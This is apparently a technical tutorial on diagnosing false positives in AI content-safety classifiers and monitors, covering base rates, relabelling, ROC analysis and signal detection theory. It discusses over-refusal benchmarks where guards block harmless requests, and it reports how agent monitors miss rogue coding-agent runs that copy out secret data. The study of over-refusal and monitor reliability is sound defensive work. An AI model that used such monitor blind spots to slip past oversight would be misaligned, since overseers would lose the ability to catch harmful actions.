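# Diagnosing False Positives in AI Content-Safety Classifiers: Representations or Decision Thresholds

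## How a safety classifier reaches a decision, and where a false positive can arise

A content-safety classifier is a program that estimates whether a message to or from an AI model breaks a safety policy. Companies that offer large language models run them on their traffic to catch requests for help with weapons, computer attacks and other serious harms. When the classifier scores a message as dangerous, the system may refuse it, cut off a half-written answer, or pass the message to a slower classifier or a human reviewer. A false positive is a harmless message that the classifier flags, and a false negative is a real violation that it lets through.

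False positives are most common where harmful and harmless requests use the same words. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with computer attacks, a field in which attackers and defenders ask very similar questions. One test set contains short, harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how the 2017 breach of the credit bureau Equifax exploited a flaw in the Apache Struts web software. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to act as the classifier, flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts and 14.09% of these security questions. A classifier that reads Gemini's internal activations and uses far less compute flagged 0.7% of the ordinary prompts and 6.71% of the security questions, but these rates don't show what causes the errors.

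### One request, five stages

Suppose a system administrator tells an AI model that one of her servers still runs the version of Apache Struts that the Equifax attackers exploited. She asks how the exploit gets in and how to check that the patch has closed the hole. The system blocks her question. There are five stages between her message and the block, and an error at any one of them is enough to cause this false positive.

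In the first stage, long before she types anything, the company writes a policy and collects training examples with labels that follow it. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) presents a guard for language models that uses a published taxonomy of 9 major risk dimensions and 28 categories, and lets operators widen, narrow or add categories while the guard is running. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) explains that Anthropic starts from a written "constitution" on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trains on synthetic examples. Labels can be wrong even when the policy is sensible, because annotators apply different criteria. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) cites the benchmarks ToxicChat and OpenAIModeration as examples of inconsistent annotation that makes evaluations unreliable. If the policy forbids any account of how an exploit works, or if annotators read it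 that way, the administrator's question counts as a violation, and a classifier that reproduces its labels perfectly will block it.

Next, a neural network turns the text x into a representation h(x), a vector of internal features. In the Gemini monitors, each token (a word or a piece of one) yields one such vector, which the developers read from a layer in the middle of the model. The later steps use only h(x), not the text itself. If the administrator's question x and an attacker's question x′ produce the same vector, so that h(x) = h(x′), then any scoring method gives both the same score. Exact equality is an extreme case, but in practice the vectors of harmless and harmful requests form two clouds, and scoring can't reliably separate requests where the clouds overlap.

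The readout turns the vector h(x) into a score s(x). In its simplest form, it takes a weighted sum and maps it to a value between 0 and 1: s(x) = σ(w·h(x) + b), where w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Consider a toy case with two features. The first measures how much exploit vocabulary a request contains, and the second measures the evidence that the writer wants to enter somebody else's system. The administrator's question gives (0.9, 0.1), and a real attack request gives (0.9, 0.9). With weights (4, 0) and b = −2, both score 0.83. With weights (0, 4) and the same b, her question scores 0.17 and the attack still scores 0.83. The representation contains the difference between the requests in both cases, but the first readout gives it no weight. Training can easily produce the first weights if nearly every training text with exploit vocabulary was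 an attack. Vocabulary is then a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicted the label in the training data but isn't what makes a request harmful.

The fourth stage compares the score with a threshold τ and flags the request if s(x) is higher. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a lightweight guard for Bangla-language prompts, refuses a prompt when the probability of the label "unsafe" reaches 0.43, and has a second setting of 0.35 for operators who want to catch more unsafe prompts. A harmless prompt with an unsafe score of 0.40 would be refused only under the second setting. Choosing τ involves judging how serious each kind of error is. Kramár and colleagues picked the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates, in which false flags on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as missed attacks.

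The last stage is the output policy, the rules that combine scores and decide what happens after a flag. In *BanglaVeilGuard*, a prompt that is not refused can still go to review if no label has a probability above 0.55. In Anthropic's system, a small classifier checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a second, larger classifier, and the final score is a weighted average of the two. Cunningham and colleagues ran this system for a month in shadow mode, on real traffic without acting on the results. The first classifier escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. If a configuration error turned escalation into refusal, the system would refuse about 110 times as many exchanges with every score unchanged, and the administrator's question could well be among them. The same group averages scores over a window of 16 tokens during training, because one token with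 a spuriously high score could otherwise flag a whole harmless text.

### The kinds of monitor in use

All monitors in current use have these stages in some form, but the stages are easier to inspect in some monitors than in others.

A fine-tuned text guard is a language model trained further to output a safety verdict. *Opir* (2026) traces the type to Llama Guard, a 2023 model built from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 around a taxonomy of six categories. The later guards that *Opir* surveys follow the same template and typically take the policy text as part of their input, so an operator can sometimes change a rule by editing the prompt. Other changes require new training. The verdict often comes from the model's ordinary output layer. The guard in *OpenGuardrails*, for example, outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and derives a confidence score from the probability of the first token. The *Qwen3Guard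 Technical Report* (2025) describes one guard that generates its verdict as text and another with an added scoring layer that rates each token as an answer streams out. Both have a middle tier, "controversial", and an operator has to decide whether messages in that tier pass. *UniGuard* (2026) also lists guards that judge an agent's whole run of actions and guards that check text against a policy the operator supplies.

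A linear probe is a small readout on activations that the monitored model already computes, so it needs no separate language model. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against roughly 8 billion for one pass through the smaller Gemma 3 4B. The Gemini monitors and the first classifier in Anthropic's system are probes, though the Gemini ones are not strictly linear. Probes also suit diagnosis, since an engineer can keep the representation and replace the readout. But *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that certain words still made its probes misfire on low-stakes texts.

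Prompt-injection detectors protect AI agents, which are language models that call tools and read e-mails, files and web pages. Attackers can plant instructions in this material, so the detector screens what the agent reads. A false alarm often triggers a second check by a slower model, which takes on the order of a second, and blocks nothing by itself. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, compared attacks with two kinds of harmless case: the same moment of the same task without the injected text, and a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. With the usual training data, their probe flagged a median 57% of the cases without injected text and 96% of the harmless notices across six open models. When they added both kinds to the training data as harmless examples, without changing the model, layer or type of probe, the rates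 fell to 16% and 9%. Since the representation had not changed, it must already have held much of the distinction, and the probe trained on the old examples made poor use of it. These figures come from applications that the training data covered. In new applications, the fuller version of their probe still raised few false alarms, but how many attacks it caught depended on the model.

Intrusion detectors in computer security are the oldest of the four kinds. They scan logs and network traffic for break-ins, either by matching known attack patterns (signature detection) or by flagging activity that is unusual for a given user or machine (anomaly detection). Their designers dealt with false alarms decades before chatbots had safety classifiers, and much of the current thinking about false alarms comes from their work.

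### Counting the errors

Four counts describe the performance of any yes-or-no classifier. Google's teaching page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* arranges them in a table called a confusion matrix. Here is one for a service that receives 1,000,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, and uses a classifier that catches 95% of the harmful requests and flags 1% of the rest.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
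|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 true positives | 9,999 false positives |
| Not flagged | 5 false negatives | 989,901 true negatives |

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful requests that the classifier flags, here 95 of 100. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless requests that it flags, here 9,999 of 999,900, or 1%. The base rate is the share of all requests that violate the policy, here 0.01%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 95 of 10,094, or about 0.9%. More than 99 of every 100 flagged requests are therefore harmless, even though the classifier correctly classifies 99% of harmless requests and 95% of harmful ones.

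With π for the base rate, the general formula is

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR).

When π is tiny, precision depends mainly on the FPR. Raising the TPR to 100% in the example would lift precision only to 1.0%. Cutting the FPR to 0.1% instead would lift it to 8.7%, and the FPR would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500 for half of the flags to be correct. Anthropic's flag rate of 0.05% would mean 500 flags per million requests. If 100 of the million requests were harmful, at most a fifth of the flags could be correct.

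Axelsson (1999) made this argument for computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* and extended it in a 2000 journal article, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. His example is a small site with a few tens of workstations that writes 1,000,000 audit records a day. Two attempted intrusions a day each leave traces in ten records, so the base rate is 20 in a million. A detector that catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on 1 record in 100,000 has a precision of 66%. With a more realistic TPR of 70%, precision is 58%. With a TPR of 100% but a seemingly low FPR of 1 in 1,000, precision is about 2%.

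Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise attacks. When he compared published test results with the required false-alarm rate, several detectors' rates were one to three orders of magnitude too high. He also argued that a security officer would soon ignore every alarm, including real ones, because studies in power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its signals are false. Axelsson admitted that nobody had run such experiments in computer security and that his base rate was an assumption. The exact FPR that a site needs depends on these points, but the arithmetic does not. Later, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* left the detector unchanged and proposed waiting-time policies for deciding how to respond, because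 acting on every signal is costly when hackers are rare.

The same calculation appears in tests of monitors for AI agents. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on runs of coding agents. In some runs, called rogue, the agent goes beyond its task, for instance by copying out secret data. One monitor, StaticGuard, matches each step against 847 text patterns. Another, LLMJudge, uses the language model GPT-4.1-mini to judge whether the step is safe. *StepShield* projected the monitors' precision to a base rate of 8.1%, the share of rogue runs in its large test set.

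| Monitor | TPR | FPR | Precision at a base rate of 8.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMJudge | 95.4% | 5.6% | 60% |
| StaticGuard | 86.1% | 77.8% | 8.9% |

StaticGuard catches most rogue runs, but its alarm raises the probability that a run is rogue only from 8.1% to 8.9%. LLMJudge looks far better, but the 8.1% base rate is much higher than in the earlier examples. At the worked example's base rate of 0.01%, LLMJudge's precision would be about 0.17%.

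These precision figures are also fragile because each FPR rests on only 108 clean runs, all written by language models. On a larger set of 1,278 runs from the same project, the order of the two monitors reverses, with an FPR of 18.6% for StaticGuard and 36.4% for LLMJudge. Felicia and colleagues trust the smaller set because the clean runs in the larger one came from the templates they had used to develop the detection patterns. They say this made those runs too easy for StaticGuard and too hard for LLMJudge. Whatever the explanation, an FPR depends on both the classifier and the harmless traffic it is tested on, as the Gemini figures for ordinary prompts and security questions also illustrate.

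### Why "too strict" is not yet a diagnosis

A large number of false positives does not alone prove that any stage of the classifier is broken. As the worked example shows, a fairly good classifier produces many of them when violations are rare. If a stage is at fault, a higher threshold is the natural repair for only one of the five. An operator who sees thousands of wrongly flagged requests will probably say that the classifier is too strict, which describes the symptom but also implies that the threshold should be raised.

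| Faulty stage | What happened to the patching question | Effect of a higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and labels | The labels treat any explanation of an exploit as a violation | Some forbidden and some permitted requests pass; the rule stays wrong |
| Representation | Her question and an attack produce the same vector | Both pass or neither does |
| Readout | The score follows exploit vocabulary | Both pass or neither does, until someone retrains the readout |
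| Threshold | Her question scores 0.40, attacks score 0.83, and τ is 0.35 | At τ = 0.5 her question passes and the attacks do not |
| Output policy | The system refused on a first flag meant only to trigger a second check | Her question may pass, along with attacks that the second check would have caught |

A classifier has a ranking failure when harmless cases score as high as violations, so that no threshold separates them. It has an operating-point failure when the scores do separate the two classes but the threshold is in the wrong place. Raising the threshold τ in response to a ranking failure reduces complaints but misses more harm, and the complaints alone don't reveal the missed harm. The opposite mistake is to spend months retraining a model whose scores were fine.

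An investigation can avoid both mistakes if it takes the tests in a fixed order.

1. Reread the flagged cases against the written policy, and measure how often the classifier flags harmless traffic. Some of the "errors" will turn out to be correct applications of a bad rule, and some will be real violations.
2. Compare the scores of the confirmed false positives with those of real violations at every possible threshold. AUROC, the probability that a random violation scores higher than a random harmless case, sums up the comparison in one number.
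3. If some threshold separates the two groups, find out which traffic the developers used to set the present one.
4. If none does, train a new readout on the same representation. Success points to the old readout, while failure points, less firmly, to the representation.
5. Change the wording of flagged requests piece by piece to find the cue that raises the score.
6. Replay the way the system combines scores over tokens, turns and classifiers, and trace what it does after a flag.

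A flag can have more than one cause, so the investigator still needs to complete the remaining steps after one gives a positive result. The investigator chooses a repair after these tests, because how many more violations the classifier would miss with each repair depends on which stage failed.

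## Confirming that the flags are errors and measuring how often they occur

The investigator first draws a random sample of everything the classifier flagged in some period, not only the cases that users complained about, and mixes in some unflagged cases so that the labellers can't assume a case was flagged. Two people then relabel each case according to the written policy. They read the same conversation that the classifier read, but they don't see its score. For each case, they note which clause of the policy decides it.

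This review of the administrator's question about the Apache Struts exploit has three possible outcomes. In the first, the policy forbids any account of how an exploit works, so the flag is correct and the administrator disagrees with the policy. She may well be right, but the people who write the policy should handle her complaint, because a classifier retrained to allow her question would no longer apply the policy correctly.

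The policy may also cover low-risk requests on purpose. For example, its writers might forbid explanations of any exploit used against a real company because they found no wording that separates defenders from attackers, even though they knew that most people who ask are harmless. Flags on these requests are also correct. Reviewers can reach this finding only if someone recorded before the review that the policy was meant to cover such requests, since otherwise they could excuse any error as deliberate caution.

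The classifier has made an error only if the policy permits her question. In the measurements below, a harmless case is one that the policy permits.

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 messages a month and flags 2,000 of them. The investigator relabels 400 flags and finds 30 plain violations, 50 cases inside the deliberate margin and 320 errors. The policy covers both the violations and the margin cases, so precision is 80 in 400, or 20%. Counting the margin cases as errors would lower precision to 7.5% and blame the classifier for 50 flags that the policy's writers intended.

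### Errors in the labels

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on an open guard model for user prompts, reviews 1,420 cases in which the guard disagreed with the labels of English safety benchmarks. The developers judged each case against their own written policy. The guard was wrong in 45.6% of the cases and the benchmark label in 51.5%, while 2.9% remained ambiguous. Of the apparent misses, 77% were harmless prompts that a benchmark had labelled harmful, such as a request for a plan for world domination. Only 3% of the apparent false positives had the wrong benchmark label.

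The corrected rates are less convincing. For the smaller of two models, the share of missed violations fell from 9.5% to 3.1%, and the FPR fell from 4.3% to 3.2%. The developers attribute the lower FPR to a larger pool of harmless prompts, since the number of false flags hardly changed. But by their percentages, the 1,420 cases included about 490 false flags and 930 misses. At an FPR of 4.3%, that means more than 11,000 harmless prompts, and adding some 700 relabelled misses to them would lower the rate only to about 4%. Averaging over benchmarks of different sizes may account for the rest of the drop. The review also covered only disagreements between the guard and the benchmark, so nobody rechecked harmless prompts that both had called harmful, and these still count as correct flags.

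Careful labellers disagree too. In *CourtGuard* (2026), three people judged the safety of model responses under one published policy. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, averaged 0.786 over nine sets of responses. Kappa corrects for chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where P is the observed share of agreeing pairs of labellers and Pₑ is the share that chance alone would produce. It ran from 1.0 on two of the sets to 0.475 on another, where the labellers were unanimous on only 64% of responses. On one set they were unanimous on 92% and kappa was still only 0.527. This happens when nearly all cases carry the same label, because chance agreement is then already high. A sample of ordinary traffic is nearly all harmless, so an investigator should report the plain agreement rate beside kappa.

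Replacing human labellers with language models doesn't settle which flags are errors. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports high disagreement between models that labelled responses about drugs and weapons in BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. For *Protect* (2025), a set of guard models for companies, a "teacher" model changed about 21% of the original labels, mostly on items wrongly marked as failures.

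Label errors of this size can swamp a small FPR. If a share ε of the cases labelled harmless are really violations, the measured rate is

measured FPR = (1 − ε)·FPR + ε·TPR.

With a true FPR of 0.1%, a TPR of 95% and ε of 0.2%, the measured rate is 0.29%, almost three times the true rate. The opposite error hides false positives. If reviewers wrongly confirm 30% of the false flags as violations, the same classifier appears to have an FPR of 0.07%. Every flag that counts towards a small FPR is therefore worth reading twice.

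### From flagged cases to a false-positive rate

Precision can be calculated from flagged cases alone, but calculating the FPR also requires the number of harmless cases, which is its denominator. In the example, 80% of the sampled flags were errors, so about 1,600 of the 2,000 flags were false positives. The flags came from a million messages, so the FPR is about 0.16%. If they had come from 50,000 messages, the precision would still be 20%, but the FPR would be about 3.2%.

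When violations are rare, the total number of messages is close to the number of harmless ones, so the relabelled flags are enough to estimate the false positive rate (FPR) well. Based on the sample of 400, about 76% to 84% of flags are wrong, which gives an FPR between 0.15% and 0.17%. Estimating how many violations the classifier missed requires labels for unflagged messages too. That estimate is needed to judge whether a repair makes the classifier miss more violations.

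A simple random sample of 2,200 messages from this traffic would include only about four flags, so sampling by score band is more efficient. The investigator divides the messages into bands by score, labels some from each band, and multiplies the share of violations in each band by the band's size to estimate how many violations it contains. The classifier's threshold here is 0.5.

| Score | Messages | Labelled | Violations found | Estimated violations in the band |
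|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 (flagged) | 2,000 | 400 | 80 | 400 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 8,000 | 400 | 8 | 160 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 90,000 | 400 | 0 | 0, at most about 675 |
| Below 0.1 | 900,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0, at most about 2,700 |

The best estimate is 560 violations, of which the classifier caught 400, a TPR of 71%. But the lowest band is so large that it could contain 2,700 violations even though all 1,000 items labeled in it were clean, and the TPR would then be only about 12%. The FPR is 0.16% in either case, because a few thousand violations barely change a denominator of almost a million.

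Pooling the labels without the weighting gives 320 false positives among 2,112 harmless cases, an FPR of 15%, which is nearly a hundred times the true figure.

### How many cases are enough

Before launch, the developers have no production flags to relabel, so they run the classifier on harmless cases and count its flags. If the true FPR is p, the probability of no flags in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. When the classifier flags none of them, setting this probability to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on p, which is about 3/n. After 3,000 harmless cases without a flag, the bound is 0.1%. A service that receives a million harmless messages a day could pass this test and still flag a thousand of them.

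Estimating a rate takes more cases than bounding it. The 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n). To pin down an FPR of 0.1% to within half its value, the margin must be 0.05 percentage points, which gives

n = (1.96/0.5)² · (1 − p)/p ≈ 15,000.

Such a sample contains only about 15 false positives, and the precision of the estimate depends on that count. Comparing two versions is harder. For an 80% chance of confirming that a repair halved the rate from 0.1% to 0.05%, the developers need roughly 47,000 harmless cases for each version if the samples are separate. The classifier has to score all of these cases, but if violations are rare in the source, people need to read only the flagged ones.

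Published tests are often far smaller. LLMJudge's 5.6% FPR in the StepShield comparison came from six flags in 108 clean runs, so its 95% interval is about 2.6% to 11.6%. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports intervals for its measurements. With an 8-billion-parameter guard model in place, 26% of 100 harmless prompts got no answer (interval 18% to 35%). That figure covers the whole system, because it includes refusals by the protected model, which refused 8% of the prompts without any guard.

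This arithmetic assumes independent cases, but false positives tend to repeat. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested intrusion detectors on logs from two commercial security services in *How Far Should We Need to Go*. One detector, Nodlink, raised 39,817 false alarms on a server that attackers had taken over to mine cryptocurrency. These came from 321 distinct entities, about 124 alarms each, because every new run of the same program counted again. In a chat service, one user who rephrases a blocked question ten times has the same effect. Sampling one message per user or per conversation avoids counting these repeats as independent cases.

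### Public sets of hard benign cases

Ordinary traffic contains few harmless requests that resemble violations, so researchers have built test sets of them. Röttger and colleagues wrote one such set, XSTest, by hand. Its safe prompts use the vocabulary of dangerous ones, such as asking how to kill a computer process or how not to bomb a test at school. According to *Safety for Whom?* (2026), the set has 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, and only refusals of the safe ones count as over-refusal.

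OR-Bench used language models instead. One model wrote harmful requests and turned them into harmless ones that still sound risky, and other models removed the rewrites that remained harmful. This produced about 80,000 prompts, with a harder subset of about 1,000. NotInject tests prompt-injection detectors on 339 harmless inputs, each containing one to three words typical of injected instructions, such as "ignore". It contains no attacks, so a detector that flags nothing gets a perfect score.

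Recent guards do fairly well on XSTest. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 4.8% for ARBITER, a guard that writes out a safe and an unsafe reading of each prompt before it decides. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, report 4.0% for LR-GUARD, a faster successor that compares the two readings in its hidden states, and they treat this as an improvement. On 250 prompts, the two rates amount to 12 and 10 errors. The confidence interval for LR-GUARD alone runs from about 2% to 7%, so a difference of two errors is no evidence that LR-GUARD is better.

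Other papers report higher rates. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested defences for diffusion language models. The undefended model refused 12.22% of XSTest prompts, and 15.56% with a defence called ReFuse. *PGuard* (2026) describes a guard from Alibaba that reads the protected model's activations. Its flag rates, averaged over XSTest and OR-Bench, were between 6.12% and 15.35%. With the 8-billion-parameter guard in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, 35% of 400 OR-Bench prompts went unanswered, again counting the protected model's own refusals.

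An operator can't read the FPR on her own traffic from any of these numbers.

| System | Hard benign cases | Other harmless cases |
|---|---|---|
| ReFuse (refusals) | 15.6% on XSTest | 0.7% on science, mathematics and coding tasks |
| PGuard (flags) | 6.1% to 15.4% on XSTest and OR-Bench | 3.7% to 5.1% on real traffic |
| LR-GUARD (flags) | 4.0% on XSTest | 5.3% on ToxicChat, 6.1% on WildGuardMix, 40.1% on AEGIS2.0 |

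The false-positive rate on a hard set isn't an upper bound on the rate in real use. LR-GUARD flagged a larger share of the harmless prompts in ToxicChat, which come from real conversations with a chatbot, than of the prompts in XSTest. Its 40.1% rate on the AEGIS2.0 benchmark may have more to do with labels than with difficulty. That version was trained on WildGuardMix, and a version trained on AEGIS2.0's own labels flagged 16.5% of the same prompts. Changing the training data changes both the labelling rule and the examples, so this comparison can't separate their effects. Relabelling the flagged prompts under one policy would separate them.

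A short calculation shows what is missing. If a share h of harmless traffic consists of hard cases, then

overall FPR = h·FPR(hard) + (1 − h)·FPR(easy).

A classifier that flags 10% of hard harmless messages and 0.05% of easy ones has an overall false positive rate (FPR) of 0.06% if one harmless message in a thousand is hard. On a security forum where one in twenty is hard, its FPR is 0.55%. Public test sets can't supply h, the share of harmless messages that are hard, because it depends on the operator's own traffic. Hard sets are still useful for comparing how often two versions of a classifier make the kind of error that users complain about, if the sets are large enough to show a difference.

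### Sorting the errors into slices

Once the errors are confirmed, the investigator groups them into slices, which are identifiable parts of the traffic such as a language, a topic or a customer. The rate for each slice is its number of false positives divided by its number of messages. Suppose that 1,140 of the month's 1,600 false positives are in English and 240 are in Hindi. If there were 950,000 English messages and 10,000 Hindi ones, the rates are 0.12% and 2.4%, so false positives are 20 times as frequent in Hindi even though English has more of them.

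False-positive rates also have to be compared within one test set. In a multilingual evaluation in *HaloGuard 1.0*, the smaller guard flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones, while the average over all languages was 23.9%. *HaloGuard 1.0* compares each group with the guard's 4.3% rate on the English benchmarks and concludes that it over-flags every group. But the guard's rate for English in the multilingual evaluation is 22.1%. Only the Indic and Southeast Asian groups are far above that figure, and the high English rate in this evaluation needs a separate explanation.

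Slices can also follow the reason for an alarm. The detectors that Xiao and colleagues tested are all anomaly detectors. On one machine, chosen because its activity changed every day, three of the five detectors had FPRs above 23% in a week without attacks. Xiao and colleagues sorted the false alarms into three groups:

- **Sparse activities** had appeared in the training data, but rarely. They made up about half of the false alarms of two detectors. In one case a Windows process ran over 2,000 scripts to collect hardware information, and each script raised an alarm.
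- **Unknown activities** had never appeared in training, such as a user downloading many images during an online meeting.
- **Semantic changes** were new file names, command-line parameters or network addresses. They caused most of Nodlink's false alarms.

Content classifiers learn from labelled examples of harm instead of from normal activity, so the groups don't apply exactly. The investigator can still ask similar questions, such as whether the training data had few harmless examples of a topic, none, or plenty in different wording.

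Grouping also saves labour, because there were a third as many clusters as false alarms and an analyst can read one case per cluster. When Xiao and colleagues clustered similar processes and treated the frequent clusters as false alarms, Nodlink's FPR on this machine fell from about 25% to about 10%. Doing this automatically risks dismissing a repeated attack, which also forms a frequent cluster.

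Some slices consist of look-alikes, legitimate work that resembles an attack. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, built a simulated company network that labels routine administration, emergency repairs, nightly backups and software launches, so that each false alarm they trigger has a known cause. One detection pipeline raised 32.7 false alarms a day, 16.0 of them look-alikes. After a language model screened the alerts, 2.7 false alarms a day remained, 2.0 of them look-alikes. The look-alikes' share rose from about half to about three quarters because the screening removed a larger share of the other false alarms. The screening also closed every alert for 17 of the 39 attacks that the pipeline had detected. These proportions will differ in a real network, where someone has to assign the causes by hand.

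Splitting the sample into slices makes the sample-size problem worse. A language with 300 harmless messages in the sample, none of them flagged, may still have an FPR of 1%. Across forty slices, about two of the 95% intervals will miss the true rate by chance, so an investigator should measure a suspicious slice again on the next month's traffic before anyone retrains the classifier for it.

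## Testing whether any threshold would separate the wrongly flagged cases from real violations

After finding a slice with too many false positives, the investigator can check whether a different threshold would have let the harmless cases pass and still caught the violations. This requires no model training, because the classifier has already computed the scores. She collects the scores of the slice's harmless cases and of real violations, moves the threshold across the full range of scores, and calculates the false positive rate and true positive rate at each position.

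An artificial example makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Its scores lie on an open-ended scale, like the weighted sum w·h(x) + b before the function σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. Ordinary harmless messages have normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Violations have mean 3 and the same standard deviation, and the threshold τ is 2. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, then

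FPR = 1 − Φ(2 − 0) = 2.3% and TPR = 1 − Φ(2 − 3) = 84.1%.

The harmless group has to include the slice's unflagged messages as well as the confirmed false positives. Every false positive scores above 2, or the classifier would not have flagged it. In the example, a random violation outscores a random false positive only about 73% of the time, but it outscores a random harmless message 98% of the time. Using only false positives would therefore make a good classifier look bad at ranking. The violations also have to include some that the classifier missed. Sampling by score band supplies both the unflagged harmless messages and the missed violations, provided that each case is weighted by the number of messages it represents.

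### Two slices with the same complaint

Suppose users in two slices complain about false positives. In Case A, the classifier scores every message in the slice 1 point too high, perhaps because the slice is a language that was rare in training. Harmless messages in this slice average 1 and violations average 4. In Case B, the slice consists of questions about computer security, and its harmless messages resemble attacks. These harmless messages average 2, while the slice's violations average 3, as they do elsewhere. All standard deviations are still 1.

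Each cell below gives the FPR and then the TPR.

| Threshold | Ordinary traffic | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9%, 97.7% | 50.0%, 99.9% | 84.1%, 97.7% |
| 2 | 2.3%, 84.1% | 15.9%, 97.7% | 50.0%, 84.1% |
| 3 | 0.1%, 50.0% | 2.3%, 84.1% | 15.9%, 50.0% |
| 4 | 0.003%, 15.9% | 0.1%, 50.0% | 2.3%, 15.9% |

Raising the threshold reduces false positives, but the classifier then misses at least as many violations as before. At the present threshold of 2, it flags 15.9% of harmless messages in Case A and 50% in Case B. Raising the threshold to 3 for the Case A slice restores exactly the rates of ordinary traffic. In Case B, the threshold must rise to 4 to lower the false positive rate to 2.3%, and at that threshold the classifier misses 84% of the slice's violations.

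Case A is an operating-point failure and Case B is a ranking failure. The FPR ends at 2.3% in both slices, so the two cases differ only in their results on real violations.

### The ROC curve and the area under it

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR against the FPR for every possible threshold. Each cell of the table is one point on such a curve. Ordinary traffic and Case A share a curve, since a threshold of 2 in one gives the same pair of rates as a threshold of 3 in the other. The curve for Case B runs below it. At an FPR of 2.3%, the TPR is 84.1% on the shared curve and 15.9% on the curve for Case B.

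AUROC is the area under this curve. It equals the probability that a random violation outscores a random harmless case, for the following reason. Put the threshold at the score of one harmless case, and the TPR at that point is the share of violations that outscore it. The average of these shares over all harmless cases is the area. With harmless scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 and violations at 0.6 and 0.9, five of the six pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 0.83. Tied pairs count as half. For two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means μ₀ and μ₁,

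AUROC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀)/√2).

This gives 0.983 both for ordinary traffic and within the slice in Case A, and 0.760 within the slice in Case B. A value of 1 means that some threshold separates the two groups perfectly, and random scores would give 0.5.

One weakness of AUROC as a test of a safety classifier is that it averages over all FPRs, including rates that no operator would accept. For example, two classifiers could both have an AUROC of 0.92. The first gives 84% of violations a higher score than any harmless message and scores the remaining violations as if they were harmless. The second gives every violation a higher score than 92% of harmless messages but a lower score than the other 8%, which could all belong to a single slice of look-alikes. At an FPR of 1%, the first catches 84% of violations and the second catches none.

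An investigator should therefore report the TPR at a fixed, low FPR alongside AUROC. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) recommend this for jailbreak detectors in *Beyond AUROC*, after finding cases of high AUROC with a low TPR. The fixed FPR should be one the operator can tolerate. Even on ordinary traffic in the worked example, where the AUROC is 0.983, the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% is only 46%. In Case B, it is below 2%.

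The overall AUROC can also stay high when the classifier performs poorly on one slice. If the slice in Case B makes up 1% of harmless traffic, the overall AUROC falls only from 0.983 to 0.981, yet the slice produces 18% of all false positives.

### Rescaling the scores

Engineers sometimes respond to false positives by recalibrating the classifier, which means converting its scores so that they read as realistic probabilities. The conversion is usually an increasing function g, so that a higher score stays higher. Then

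s(x) > τ exactly when g(s(x)) > g(τ).

Every threshold on the original score scale has a counterpart on the recalibrated scale that flags the same messages, so the pairs of FPR and TPR, the ROC curve and the AUROC stay the same. Recalibration makes the threshold easier to interpret and can move the operating point if the threshold keeps its old value, but it can't fix a ranking failure.

Rounding, by contrast, creates ties. If a guard outputs 1.00 for thousands of messages whose underlying scores differ, no threshold on the rounded scores can separate them. A guard that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" gives a single point on the ROC curve, so the investigator needs the probability behind the label.

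Rescaling scores differently for different slices can also change the curve. Suppose half of all traffic belongs to the slice in Case A, and violations are equally common in both halves. The AUROC over all traffic is then 0.971. Subtracting 1 from every score in the slice raises it to 0.983, because harmless messages in the slice then outrank fewer violations from outside it.

### Sensitivity and criterion

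Psychologists separated the two kinds of failure long before content classifiers existed. In signal detection theory, a person or machine that has to answer "yes" or "no" compares some internal quantity with a cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the means of the two distributions in standard deviations. The criterion c is the distance of the cut-off from the point halfway between the means, and a negative c indicates a bias towards "yes". Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give formulas that need only the two rates:

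d′ = Φ⁻¹(TPR) − Φ⁻¹(FPR) and c = −½[Φ⁻¹(TPR) + Φ⁻¹(FPR)],

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Here are the results for a threshold of 2.

| | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 3 | 0.5 |
| Case A | 3 | −0.5 |
| Case B | 1 | −0.5 |

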